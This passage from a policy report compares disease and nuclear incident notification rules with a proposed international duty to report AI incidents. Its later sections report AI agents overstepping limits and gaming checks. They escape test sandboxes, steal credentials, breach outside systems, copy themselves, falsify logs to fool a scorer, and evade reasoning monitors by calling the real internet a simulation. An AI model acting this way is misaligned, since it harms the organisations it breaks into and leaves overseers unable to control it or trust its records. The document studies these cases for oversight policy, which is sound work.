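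The longest delay came after the notification. WHO declared Ebola an international emergency on 8 August 2014, 138 days after it announced the outbreak, though it had the legal power to do so all along. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, had warned in June that the epidemic was out of control. The Associated Press later obtained internal emails in which WHO officials worried that a declaration would anger the affected countries and damage their economies.

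About 11,000 people died in the West African Ebola epidemic. Some of the reviews cited in *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)* concluded that better preparation and a faster, more coordinated response might have prevented most of those deaths. That is hard to prove, but prompt notification clearly does little good if the organization that receives it waits months to act.

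### COVID-19 from the first alarm to the emergency

In Wuhan, the Chinese city where doctors first recognized COVID-19, the alarm came much sooner than in Guinea.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| First half of December 2019 | The first known patients fell ill. |
| 27 December | A hospital reported unexplained pneumonia to the district disease control center. A private laboratory told another hospital that a patient's sample contained a new coronavirus. |
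| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals two urgent internal notices, which leaked online. |
| 31 December | The commission announced 27 cases. WHO's China office found the announcement, and its headquarters picked up a ProMED-mail post about the leak. |
| 1 January 2020 | WHO sent China a verification request. Wuhan's police announced that they had taken action against eight people for spreading rumors. |
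| 3 January | China told WHO of 44 cases. |
| 5 January | WHO alerted all states and published its first notice. |
| 11 January | A research team in Shanghai published the virus's genome. |
| 20 January | China confirmed that the virus spread between people. |
| 30 January | WHO declared an international emergency. |

WHO therefore learned of the outbreak from published sources, as it had with SARS, and had to ask China about it. The limit for a first reply or acknowledgment was 24 hours. China sent information two days after the request, and WHO had asked again in the meantime.

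National officials seem to have received their first report on 30 or 31 December, so the central government may still have met the 72-hour notification limit, though the district center had known since 27 December. If the notification period had started when any authority received a credible report, as suggested earlier for AI incidents, a 48-hour limit would have expired on 29 December, before the notices leaked.

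The information China held back after 3 January was more important than those few days. Other countries needed the genome to develop tests. According to the Associated Press, government laboratories had decoded it by 2 or 3 January, more than a week before anyone published it. On 3 January the National Health Commission ordered laboratories not to publish results about the virus without permission. The Shanghai team published anyway, and the authorities closed its laboratory the next day for what they called rectification.

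Officials were also slow to admit how the disease was spreading. Wuhan's official count stayed at 41 cases from 11 to 16 January, even though Thailand had found an infected traveler from the city on 13 January. The Associated Press obtained documents showing that the head of the health commission privately gave provincial officials a grim assessment on 14 January. The public learned on 20 January that the disease was spreading between people.

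Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, said on state television on 27 January that, as a local official, he could release information only after the central government had authorized it. A local government in that position cannot warn the public without that authorization, even if its doctors raise the alarm early.

China's government denies that it covered anything up. In a June 2020 white paper, it said that it had acted openly and responsibly, had regularly informed WHO and other countries from 3 January, and had shared the genome on 12 January. It also said that scientists needed time to understand an unknown virus. This is a fair point about the first days, and the world did get the genome much faster than in 2003. But the need for time does not explain why laboratories that already had the genome could not publish it. The authorities conceded one mistake when Wuhan's police withdrew their reprimand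 of Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues and then died of the disease.

### Whether the rules or the states failed

Two reviews for WHO's members examined this record in 2021 and differed in emphasis. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark, blamed the design of the system. The panel called the alert system "too slow—and too meek", as quoted in Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*. It also concluded that the regulations "constrain rather than facilitate rapid action", as quoted in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)* (Phelan and Gostin, 2025).

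The panel wanted WHO to be able to publish information about an outbreak without the government's approval. It also recommended that, as a precaution, WHO and governments assume a new respiratory disease can spread between people until they have evidence that it cannot.

The second review came from an expert committee that WHO had convened to examine the regulations themselves. It also found that early alert and notification had failed, but it put more of the blame on states that had not complied. Berman and Sharma (2024) write in *The New Amendments to the International Health Regulations (77th WHA, 2024)* that the committee considered poor compliance with the duty to prepare a major cause of the failed response. It wanted governments to make the regulations a responsibility of their highest officials and WHO to use the powers it already had.

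Both reviews have a point, but their points apply to different weeks. If WHO had been free to publish at once, it could have warned the world on 31 December or 1 January instead of 5 January, four or five days earlier. But it would have had little to publish beyond what was already on the internet, since China held the genome and the evidence of spread between people. Not having that information was the greater loss, and a right to publish would not have given WHO access to it.

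The precautionary approach would probably have helped more. Doctors and border officials could have treated the disease as contagious and taken precautions from early January, without waiting for China to confirm it. The same approach would suit AI incidents. When an agent of unknown origin is attacking servers, other governments should assume it can reach theirs until someone shows it cannot.

Phelan and Gostin note that many governments also failed to prepare properly after WHO's declaration of 30 January. Some reacted only on 11 March, when WHO's director-general called the outbreak a pandemic. That word had no legal meaning under the regulations at the time, although journalists reported the statement as a formal declaration.

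### South Africa and the omicron variant

South Africa was unusually quick to report a new variant of the coronavirus in 2021. It notified WHO on 24 November, 15 days after the earliest confirmed sample, which dated from 9 November, and announced the variant publicly the next day. WHO named the variant omicron on 26 November.

Other states responded by restricting travel. Britain announced on the evening of 25 November that it would suspend flights from six southern African countries, and the European Union and the United States announced similar restrictions the next day. WHO advised against such bans. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its skill at detecting variants.

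The bans probably achieved little. Dutch scientists later found omicron in samples taken in the Netherlands on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's announcement. Britain dropped its restrictions in mid-December because the variant was already spreading at home. A defender of the bans could say that governments did not know in November that omicron had already spread, and wanted to gain a few days. But Berman and Sharma say that South Africa suffered both economic losses and damage to its reputation as a result.

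The IHR let a state impose travel bans that go beyond WHO's advice if it has scientific grounds, restricts travel no more than it needs to and explains its reasons to WHO. WHO can ask the state to reconsider, but the regulations provide no penalty if it refuses.

Berman and Sharma think that China probably hesitated in 2019 because it feared the same treatment. It is harder to show that the bans stopped anyone from reporting afterwards. South African scientists promptly reported two more variants in the spring of 2022. Their country has a free press and independent laboratories that share data with researchers abroad, so its government could not easily have kept the variants secret. A government with more control over its scientists might have decided after the bans not to report.

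### Detection, suppression and the international rule

The research plan *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* distinguishes a state's capacity to detect an outbreak and report it to the national level from its willingness to tell other countries. This is a fairly good way to sort the cases.

In Guinea and Mexico, the main problem before notification was detecting the disease. Neither government is known to have hidden what it knew at the start. A stricter duty to report would not have helped doctors recognize a disease they had never seen, because they needed laboratories and training to do so.

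In 2019 China was able to detect and identify a new disease quickly. Its doctors noticed the pneumonia within about three weeks of the first known illness, and its laboratories sequenced the genome within another week. China failed in its duty because officials suppressed the information, first in Wuhan and then at the national level, where they controlled the results. The international rule made this easier to get away with, because it allowed the reporting deadline to start late and did not specifically require a state to share the genome.

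The international system was responsible for the remaining failures. WHO waited too long to declare an emergency over Ebola. In January 2020 it had no level of alert short of a full emergency, and its expert committee was split when it first met about COVID-19 on 22 and 23 January. States that imposed travel bans in 2009 and 2021 went unpunished. None of these problems came from a government's failure to report, so a rule that dealt only with notification would not have fixed them.

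### What the 2024 amendments changed

The June 2024 amendments added an alert called a "pandemic emergency". WHO's director-general can declare one when an infectious disease is already an international emergency, has spread widely or is likely to, threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies, and needs a rapid, coordinated response from whole governments. It is meant to prevent a repeat of early 2020, when many states did not take the ordinary emergency declaration seriously.

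The new level sits above the existing one. Many experts had asked instead for a lower level that would warn states before an outbreak became a full emergency. Berman and Sharma describe one proposal in which the first of three levels would have covered a high-risk outbreak in a single country. Other experts objected that an intermediate alert would fragment the system further. The new, higher level can only speed up the response to a danger that WHO has already recognized, so it cannot make the first warning come earlier.

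The amendments also created a committee of all the states parties to help implement the regulations. Phelan and Gostin point out that this is the first mechanism for getting governments to comply. The committee can offer advice and support but cannot punish anyone. Gostin served on a committee that advised on the amendments, and he and Phelan consider them a major but incomplete achievement. Each state must also name a national authority to coordinate its work on the regulations, and a new financial mechanism should help poorer countries pay for that work. The funding may improve early warning more than the committee will, because much of the delay in the African studies came before detection.

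The amendments changed the notification rules only modestly, by explicitly mentioning unexplained respiratory clusters in Annex 2 and using firmer wording on consulting WHO. The negotiators left out any duty to share a pathogen's genetic sequence because richer and poorer countries disagreed about who should benefit from the data. They also did not clarify the rules on travel restrictions, although the expert committee that reviewed the proposals had recommended changing the incentives so that states would lose less by reporting early. Berman and Sharma describe the new mechanisms as mostly soft, consultative or voluntary, and note that states had weakened them during the negotiations.

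If the amended rules had been in force in December 2019, Annex 2 would have described the Wuhan cluster almost word for word, and China would have had less room to argue that it did not qualify. But the mayor would still have needed permission to speak, the reporting deadline would still have run from the national government's assessment, and the laboratories could still have withheld the genome. If China had broken the rules, the matter would have gone to a committee with no power to punish it.

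The amendments took effect in September 2025, and on 14 November Ethiopia publicly confirmed its first outbreak of Marburg virus disease, a close relative of Ebola. The example is encouraging but a weak test of the amendments, because many African governments already reported such outbreaks quickly. The 2024 figures from Moussana and colleagues provide a baseline for detection and reporting inside countries, but they do not cover notification to WHO, which the amended duty governs.

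Negotiators on an AI agreement could avoid the gap over the genome of the COVID-19 virus by naming the technical evidence that a state must share. That evidence would include the signs other countries need to recognize the AI system, and the state would have to share them even if it were still investigating. The sample article on notices leaves those signs to later messages. Given the experience with COVID-19, it would be safer to require a state to send them as soon as any of its authorities has them.

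## What makes a state report against its interest

When Peru reported an outbreak of cholera in 1991, its South American neighbors immediately banned Peruvian food. The country lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health and lost work, as Laxminarayan and Malani note in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (2006). A government that expects such losses has a good reason not to report, even if a treaty requires it to.

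### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a government knows about an AI incident and can either report it or conceal it. The model below is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Reporting costs the state C, for example in lost trade and lawsuits. Concealment costs nothing if nobody finds out. If somebody does, the state pays C anyway, plus a penalty P for having hidden the incident. If the probability of discovery is d, concealment costs d(C + P) on average, so the state reports when

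C < d(C + P).

With C = 10 and P = 15, concealment costs 25d on average, and the state reports only if d is above 0.4. Help worth 4, given only to states that report promptly, cuts the net cost of reporting to 6 and the threshold to 0.24. Other changes to the example also move the threshold:

| Change to the example | The state reports if d is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Help worth 4 for prompt reporters | 0.24 |
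| Penalty doubled to 30 | 0.25 |
| Cost halved to 5 for every state | 0.25 |
| Cost halved to 5 for prompt reporters only | 0.20 |
| No penalty | It never reports |

The most important case for a treaty is one where a state that hides an incident faces no greater penalty than one that reports it. Even near-certain discovery then gives the state no reason to report. Neither the nuclear nor the health rules impose a fine, so the penalty for hiding an incident is mainly lost trust.

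A formal penalty would be hard to apply. Laxminarayan and Malani point out that WHO can prove a state hid an outbreak only after the outbreak has become an epidemic. By then other countries have usually restricted trade, so further sanctions add little, and few governments want to punish a country whose people are dying. Penalties for hiding a disastrous AI incident would face the same problems.

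The simple model's biggest omission is the harm that delay does to the state itself. In Laxminarayan and Malani's own model, a report brings medical help, which makes an epidemic less likely. A state reports if its immediate trade losses are smaller than the expected epidemic losses that this help would prevent. Suppose the trade losses are 10, an epidemic would cost 100, and help cuts its probability from 30% to 15%. Reporting then prevents an expected loss of 15, so the state should report even if nobody would otherwise discover the outbreak. A government that cares little about its population will count an epidemic as a smaller loss and report less readily.

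For AI, how much a state is harmed by delaying a report depends on who the victims are. If an escaped agent is attacking a government's power grid, that government loses a lot by waiting for help. But when OpenAI's model got into Australia's Medicare portal, the damage was in Australia, and the delay did almost no harm to the United States.

The simple model also assumes that the government knows about the incident. A state that does not want to report can avoid having anything to report by not looking for incidents. Laxminarayan and Malani show that outside money for disease surveillance may not fix this, because a government can respond by cutting its own spending. If the money comes with a condition that WHO sees the results, a reluctant government has a further reason to cut back. An AI treaty should therefore require states to make companies report incidents to them, so that it is harder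 for a government to remain uninformed.

A government also contains many decision-makers. Field epidemiologists in *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* described political and bureaucratic obstacles below the national level, and shortages of staff and laboratory capacity. A local official may hide an outbreak to protect their career even when the country would gain from reporting it.

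### Independent detection

Outsiders can make discovery more likely. In 2017, air filters in Europe picked up a cloud of ruthenium-106. Since 1997, WHO and Canada's public health agency have run a system that searches online news in several languages for signs of disease outbreaks.

According to *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025), this system alerted WHO on 27 November 2002 to a possible influenza outbreak in southern China, 76 days before China reported SARS. WHO asked China for information, and China dismissed the request. Under the old rules, WHO could not publish what it had found without China's consent, so the early detection put little pressure on the government.

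The revised health regulations let WHO share such information without consent, and Ge tested whether this led states to report more. The study counted WHO's published outbreak notices for 151 countries from 1996 to 2019 and used votes in the UN General Assembly to measure each country's political distance from the United States. Ge expected reporting to increase most among distant countries. They can expect more border closures and less aid when they report an outbreak, so they had the strongest reason to hide one when WHO could not share the information without their consent.

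From 2005 on, notices about countries distant from the United States increased relative to notices about countries close to it. Ge found no such increase for countries distant from China or Russia. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the estimate more than quadruples when the calculation allows each country to follow its own trend. Because WHO can now publish a notice on its own, more notices need not mean more cooperation, but the result held when Ge removed those with no sign that the government had cooperated. The increase may also partly reflect SARS, which changed what governments expected of one another at about the same time. Ge tried to account for this with a measure of each country's rule of law, which is a rough substitute for measuring those expectations directly.

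No instrument detects an AI incident in another country the way an air filter can detect a nuclear accident. Several other sources could reveal a hidden incident, but each has a weakness.

| Source | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Victims' logs | A break-in and how it happened | Often do not show whose agent it was |
| Companies that run the models | What a model did and what its instructions were | May not look, or may prefer to keep quiet |
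| Government evaluators | Dangerous behavior during tests | Work for a government that may want to conceal it |
| Whistleblowers | Thefts and failures inside a company | Risk their jobs and, in some countries, prison |

The first two sources produced the best-known cases of 2026, the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government evaluators. This is encouraging because it shows that incidents can come to light without a government's help, but the number of undiscovered incidents is unknown. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do.

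Some types of incident are therefore much more likely to be discovered than others. An attack on a foreign company leaves traces on that company's computers, which would be more useful if, as GovAI proposes, agents could be identified more reliably and developers had to preserve certain data. The theft of a model's weights, or a model that deceives its developer, may leave no evidence outside the company. Whistleblowers are probably the best hope of discovering these incidents, and an international body should be able to accept their reports in confidence. Publicity also helps. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* found that outbreaks are reported faster where people have internet access and a free press, although such countries differ from others in many ways.

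Even suspicion can push a state to report. If other countries restrict trade because they fear an outbreak, silence no longer protects the state, so it has less to lose by reporting. Laxminarayan and Malani suggest that WHO could use this by offering to inspect countries and confirm that they have no outbreak.

Suppose four countries have a 10%, 20%, 40% and 50% chance of an outbreak, but outsiders know only that the average is 30%. The two safest countries gain from an inspection, because outsiders have been treating them as riskier than they are. Once those two have accepted, outsiders know that the average for the other two is 45%, so the country at 40% also gains from an inspection. Outsiders can then infer that the last country, which still refuses, has a 50% chance.

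The argument assumes that inspectors find every outbreak. Inspectors looking for AI incidents could not be sure of finding them all today, since they might miss a stolen copy of a model or an agent that had falsified its logs. An inspection that found nothing would still have some value, but the government would have to let foreigners examine its leading companies.

### Lowering the cost of a report

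International health law has long tried to reduce the harm that reporting disease does to the state that reports it. States notify one another of disease and, in return, limit health measures that harm trade, a bargain that *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* traces to an 1851 conference on cholera. The revision of the health regulations had the same two aims, according to the briefing note *Outbreak-Related Travel Restrictions*.

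Worsnop argues in *Provoking Barriers* (2017) that states cannot credibly promise not to impose excessive restrictions once an outbreak is public. The omicron travel bans of 2021 are a recent example of such restrictions. Ge cites research in which WHO's advice against travel bans reduced public support for them, but also research showing that leaders of democracies with weak health systems may still impose bans as political cover.

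Worsnop's *Concealing Disease* (2019) used data on how promptly states reported outbreaks from 1996 to 2014 to examine whether such costs delay reports. It found that unwillingness to report, as well as a lack of capacity, caused delays. Like other studies of reporting delays, it leaves out outbreaks that states successfully hid, so it may well understate the problem.

Saudi Arabia's vaccination rule for pilgrims provides a more direct test. After an outbreak of meningitis during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, the country required pilgrims to be vaccinated and reportedly focused most on travelers from countries where the disease was common. The vaccine cost $55, more than many of them could afford. A government that reported meningitis could therefore make the pilgrimage harder for its own citizens.

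*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) compares reports from 54 African countries before and after this change. Relative to the earlier trend, an additional 5% of countries stopped reporting any meningitis each year. Reporting fell much more outside the "meningitis belt", the group of African countries with a history of big outbreaks. Only countries outside the belt could plausibly claim to have no cases. This fits the simple model, in which the states least likely to be caught stop reporting when it would harm them more.

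Vaccination might also have prevented some outbreaks, but then reports should have fallen sharply inside the belt as well. The comparison with measles, which the Saudi rules did not affect, is weaker evidence. Using measles reports to allow for other changes over time reduced the estimated drop to 3.4% a year, which was only marginally significant.

An AI agreement could limit how other states respond to a notice. They would need to be free to block a dangerous system, but they could agree to restrict only that system, publish their reasons, and lift the restriction after a fixed period unless they renewed it. A government that wanted an excuse to shut out foreign AI companies might ignore these limits, but the limits would at least make it easier to see that it was punishing a state for reporting.

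Confidential notices also reduce what a state loses by reporting, but mainly for near misses and incidents still under investigation, since a large attack will soon be public anyway.

The third method is no-fault reporting, as in the sample article on notices. For companies, GovAI recommends piloting "safe harbor arrangements", which protect those that report early and candidly. Between states, the agreement could bar other governments from using a notice as evidence in a claim for compensation. They could still sue over the incident using other evidence, so a careless government could not escape responsibility just by reporting it.

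No-fault protection should have a time limit, because a state that reports an incident only after a newspaper has exposed it should not get the same protection as one that reported promptly. In the example above, halving the loss for every state lowers the threshold to 0.25, but halving it only for prompt reporters lowers it to 0.20.

### Help for states that report

Governments adopted the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* on the same day in 1986 as the convention on notification. It entered into force in February 1987, and 112 states were parties by 2016. Under the convention, states tell the IAEA what help they could provide if an accident happens in another member country. A state that receives a request must promptly say whether it can help, but it does not have to help.

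The assistance convention rewards reporting only indirectly. A government has to admit that it has a problem before it can ask for help, but help is not limited to states that gave prompt notice.

The vaccine program that followed a large meningitis epidemic in 1996 rewarded reporting more directly. WHO set up a group that supplied subsidized vaccine to countries whose reported weekly cases passed a set threshold. According to Laxminarayan and colleagues, the share of countries reporting meningitis then began to rise by about 6% a year relative to the trend before the Saudi rules. This result held up when they compared it with measles, so their evidence that help encourages reports is stronger than their evidence that costs discourage them. WHO also introduced a standard reporting method at the time, which probably accounts for part of the rise. But the method should have helped most inside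 the meningitis belt, and the rise was larger outside it. Laxminarayan and colleagues caution that a study of this kind cannot prove cause and effect.

A state that reports an AI incident could receive specialists to help trace an agent, technical signs from other victims, and early access to fixes for the software the agent had exploited. Poorer countries would value this help most. Laxminarayan and Malani's model implies that help is a weaker incentive for states with ample resources, such as the United States and China. Yet neither can shut down a server on the other's territory or read the logs of a victim abroad. A promise that foreign authorities would act within hours on requests to do these things might be worth more to them than money or experts.

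Emergency help should go to every state that asks, whether or not it reported promptly. If an AI system is spreading, other countries need to stop it even when the government responsible has lied about it. Limits on trade restrictions, no-fault protection and money for repairs could be reserved for states that report promptly.

### Whether competitors would reveal their failures

States in a race to build the most capable AI have further reasons to hide a failure. A notice could reveal how advanced a secret model is, or show a rival which safeguards do not work. The most sensitive failures also tend to happen inside a company, where others are least likely to discover them. On this view, states with a duty to report would report only incidents that were minor or already public.

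The usual argument, that states will report incidents because they want each other's warnings, holds only if a state that conceals an incident stops receiving warnings, which requires the other side to find out. China and the United States do have reason to want each other's warnings, since an AI agent that escapes in one country could damage networks in the other. This is presumably why the two governments agreed on an incident channel. But because the argument depends on detection, it is fairly convincing for attacks that leave traces abroad and much less so for a theft or failure that stays inside a laboratory.

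The evidence from companies' behavior in 2026 is mixed. Despite competing fiercely with other developers, OpenAI told Services Australia about a breach that the agency had not noticed, but it took at least 29 days to do so. Governments can also keep secrets more easily than companies can.

Better evidence would come from incidents that surface later through a victim, a leak or a whistleblower. Investigators could ask when the government first knew and whether it had warned anyone before the incident became public. The objection would look much weaker if Washington or Beijing had sent warnings about thefts or near misses that the other could not have discovered, but it would look right if warnings had gone out only after the news broke. An absence of warnings would prove little, since there might have been nothing to report.

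The response to the first few warnings would also affect whether states kept reporting. If a recipient used a warning to justify banning the sender's AI companies, or exploited the flaw it described, the sender would have little reason to send another.

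## Whether the duty works in a fast or a gradual loss of control

A government willing to warn other states can do so only once it knows of an incident, and the warning helps only if those states still have time to act. They may have a few hours in a fast loss of control, while a gradual one may never produce an incident to report. Drafters can use the nuclear and health rules as templates for both cases, replacing the radioactive release or the disease with an AI system outside human control.

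### How fast the incidents of 2026 moved

The Hugging Face breach has the best-documented timeline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its agents regained internet access on 8 July, found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. By 12 July they had taken more credentials from servers in four regions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that more than 50 agents joined their unauthorized message board within a few hours of the first message.

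An agent can reach other organizations even faster if they install its software themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which a model published a malicious package on a public software site. The site's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it.

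Newer models are even more capable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network with stronger defenses than its earlier ones and no planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models compromised this network in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the Hugging Face breach, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra needed about five hours, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and nobody was actively defending the network, so a real attack might well take longer.

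In July, OpenAI could stop its agents by ending the test runs, because the models were running on its own computers. An agent that copied its weights to other people's servers would be much harder to stop. No developer has disclosed such a case, but researchers at the University of Toronto have demonstrated something close to it. According to Matias and Zhang, the researchers used publicly available models in June 2026 to power a worm, a program that spreads from device to device by itself, and the worm adapted its strategy as it spread.

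### An escape, hour by hour

Suppose an agent escapes while an American company is testing it, copies its weights to servers abroad and, from the eighth hour on, doubles its number of servers every eight hours. The numbers are invented, but eight hours is longer than GPT-6.2 Astra needed for AISI's hardest network.

| Hours after the escape | What happens | Servers abroad running the agent | What a warned state could still do |
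|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent reaches the internet. Nobody notices. | 0 | Look for signs of a break-in |
| 8 | It takes over servers at a hosting company in Ireland. | 5 | Disconnect the servers and revoke the stolen passwords |
| 24 | The developer, which noticed the escape two hours ago, has stopped the test but found that the agent copied itself. It tells the US government. | 20, in three countries | Ask a few cloud providers to shut down every known copy |
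| 48 | Copies are running in eight countries. | 160 | Search for unknown copies and isolate the networks where they turn up |
| 56 | A hospital group in Brazil loses access to its patient records. This is the first serious harm. | 320 | Protect hospitals and power grids that the agent has not reached |
| 72 | Copies are running in more than 20 countries. | 1,280 | Keep essential services running without the affected networks |

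At hour 24, other states could still contain the agent. Their computer emergency response teams could ask the hosting companies to stop the copies and save the logs, which may show where the agent went next. Companies whose passwords the agent had stolen could revoke them to keep it out. An advanced model needs expensive chips that relatively few data centers have, so a handful of cloud providers could check most of the places it might be running. A small model that runs on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

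By hour 48 nobody has a complete list of the servers, and isolating a network has become a difficult choice. A hospital that disconnects from the internet keeps the agent out but may also lose access to laboratory results. By hour 72, shutting down one server achieves little because other copies can replace it. A country the agent has not yet reached can still fix vulnerable software, block known addresses and take its backups offline.

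### When each rule would require a notice

Under the nuclear template, the United States would have to notify the states at risk "forthwith" at hour 24, because the agent has crossed a border and could endanger other countries. The rule does not require that harm has already occurred. The weak point is that the US government decides for itself whether the danger is significant. If its lawyers spent 12 hours on the question, the agent would spread from 20 servers to 57 in that time.

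A willing government could give notice just as quickly under the health template. An escape is plainly unexpected and poses a significant risk abroad, so officials could answer yes to two of the four questions within minutes. But the rules allow 48 hours for the assessment and another 24 for the notice, so a reluctant government could wait until hour 96, a day after the end of the example. If escapes were on a list of events that states must always report, like smallpox, officials could skip the assessment and would have to give notice by hour 48.

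A rule that required confirmed harm, as most of the EU and California definitions do, would not apply until hour 56. Harm to the Brazilian hospital, the first victim, would then trigger the warning.

| Rule | Latest notice, in hours after the escape | Servers by then |
|---|---|---|
| Alert within one hour of the company's report | 25 | 22 |
| Nuclear template, with 12 hours of legal debate | 36 | 57 |
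| Health template, with escapes on the list of events that states must always report | 48 | 160 |
| Immediate notice after confirmed harm | 56 | 320 |
| Health template, with a full assessment | 96 | 10,240 |

The last figure is probably too high, because the agent would run short of suitable servers and defenders would react. A lower figure would not change the order of the rules.

The 24-hour limit suggested earlier for a short list of the most serious incidents would also expire at hour 48, which is too late in this example. That limit is reasonable for the first full notice, but a shorter message needs to come before it. The example also makes the optimistic assumption that the company reports within two hours. Under California's ordinary 15-day limit, the government might not hear of the escape until long after the hospital did.

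The nuclear rules are the better starting point for a fast loss of control because they require immediate notice of a danger that has not yet harmed anyone. An AI reporting duty could also borrow two features of the health rules, the list of events that states must report without first assessing them and WHO's power to act on reports from sources other than the state concerned.

### What a provisional alert would add

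The shorter message would be a provisional alert. In it, the sender would warn that an AI system may be out of control, describe how to recognize the system and state that the information may be wrong. The sender would have to confirm, correct or withdraw the alert within a day. Recipients could begin with less disruptive steps, such as searching their logs, replacing exposed passwords and calling in staff, and delay more disruptive ones, such as disconnecting a hospital, until they knew more. If the alert proved false, most recipients would have lost a night's work.

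OpenAI's announcements in July show how useful an incomplete message can be. OpenAI published a short statement on 21 July and its full technical report five weeks later. On 31 July, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), a bulletin from Thailand's computer emergency response team, relayed the news that the incident had affected more outside organizations than OpenAI had first reported.

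But the short statement had already led Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and by the next day had identified three incidents in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems. If OpenAI had said nothing until its report was ready, the search might have started a month later.

The first alert may also come from the victim's country. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose agents had attacked it. Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm. In the meantime, the agents were still attacking OpenAI's own research network. A government that receives an alert should therefore also ask the AI developers in its country to check whether the agent is theirs. In the example, if the Irish hosting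 company had called the police at hour 12, Ireland could have warned everyone about 12 hours before the United States knew of the escape.

### When nobody knows there is anything to report

The developer in the example notices the escape within 22 hours. OpenAI took 11 days to notice after its agents regained internet access, despite earlier signs. OpenAI writes that in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant that observation was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the models under evaluation ran on a system that the company did not monitor by default.

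Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for longer. The earliest of the three it found in July dated from April, and the two victims it managed to reach had noticed nothing. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search of about 141,000 test runs had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. Each of the runs involved lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so an agent did its damage in a day or so and Anthropic learned of it months later.

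None of those models had tried to hide what it did, and an agent that did could be much harder to catch. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the records they examined from the Hugging Face breach. The falsifications were small, and the agents meant them to fool an automated scoring system, not human investigators, but investigators rely on the same records.

Automated monitors can also fail. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning missed the incident with the malicious package when Anthropic tested them, because the model kept describing the real internet as a simulation. Other monitors would have caught it. The problem may be getting worse, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening.

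Sometimes only the developer knows about an incident. From mid-May, OpenAI's agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki about coding. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* says that the company had known about this for weeks when outside researchers published the evidence. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the case because it resembled ones it had already shared. Fortune (2026) reported that the same researchers soon found unauthorized activity on more websites.

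The nuclear rules do little about undetected incidents, because they require a state to report an accident but not to look for one. They work partly because radioactive material sets off detectors abroad. The health rules are better here because they also oblige states to strengthen their capacity to detect outbreaks, as Villarreal (2022) explains in *The Multilevel Dimension of Rules-Based Disease Surveillance beyond the State*.

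An AI agreement could copy this by obliging states to make developers keep records of what their agents do, search those records regularly and let outside experts check a sample. If a search turned up an old incident, the state would still have to report it, because the stolen passwords might still work and the victims might not know. Closer monitoring can shorten the delay. According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026), in September OpenAI disclosed another escape within about a week, although the escape showed that the company's earlier security upgrades had been insufficient.

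A regular search still depends on somebody recognizing the evidence. If an agent leaves no trace that its developer or victims can interpret, governments will have nothing to report, whatever the deadline.

### Why a gradual loss has no reporting date

In a gradual loss of control, people may know everything that is happening and still have no incident to report. Suppose banks, hospitals and ministries leave more and more decisions to AI systems over ten years. At first employees check each decision, then they check a few, and eventually the people who knew how to do the work retire. By the end, these organizations could not switch the systems off without shutting down, but no government could name the day this became true.

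A gradual loss of control would be an ongoing condition. Gomez and colleagues' main example of such a condition is psychological harm from chatbots. Their test case involves 500,000 ChatGPT users, a figure that comes from an OpenAI estimate and equals about 0.07% of the chatbot's weekly users. A second example is closer to a loss of control. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models for "disempowerment potential", roughly the risk that a conversation weakens a person's own judgment. It found severe potential in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

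These figures show how hard it is to apply a rule about events to harm spread across many conversations. They do not show that humans are losing control of AI, and many of the people in OpenAI's estimate may have been ill before they used a chatbot. When Gomez and colleagues applied their own criteria to harm of this kind, they found that the conditions about international spread were always met. A state that followed them would have to report every week, and other governments would soon stop reading the reports. If officials instead decided that no single conversation was serious enough, they would never report a problem affecting half a million people.

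The nuclear template would never apply to a gradual loss of control, since there is no accident and no release. The health template is only slightly better. Officials could say every day that the harm is serious and affects other countries, which gives the two "yes" answers that require a report, or they could treat each case separately and find that none qualifies. The template might lead to a report if a new model doubled the number of users in crisis within a month, but probably not if the same increase took five years.

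### Reporting a change in the figures

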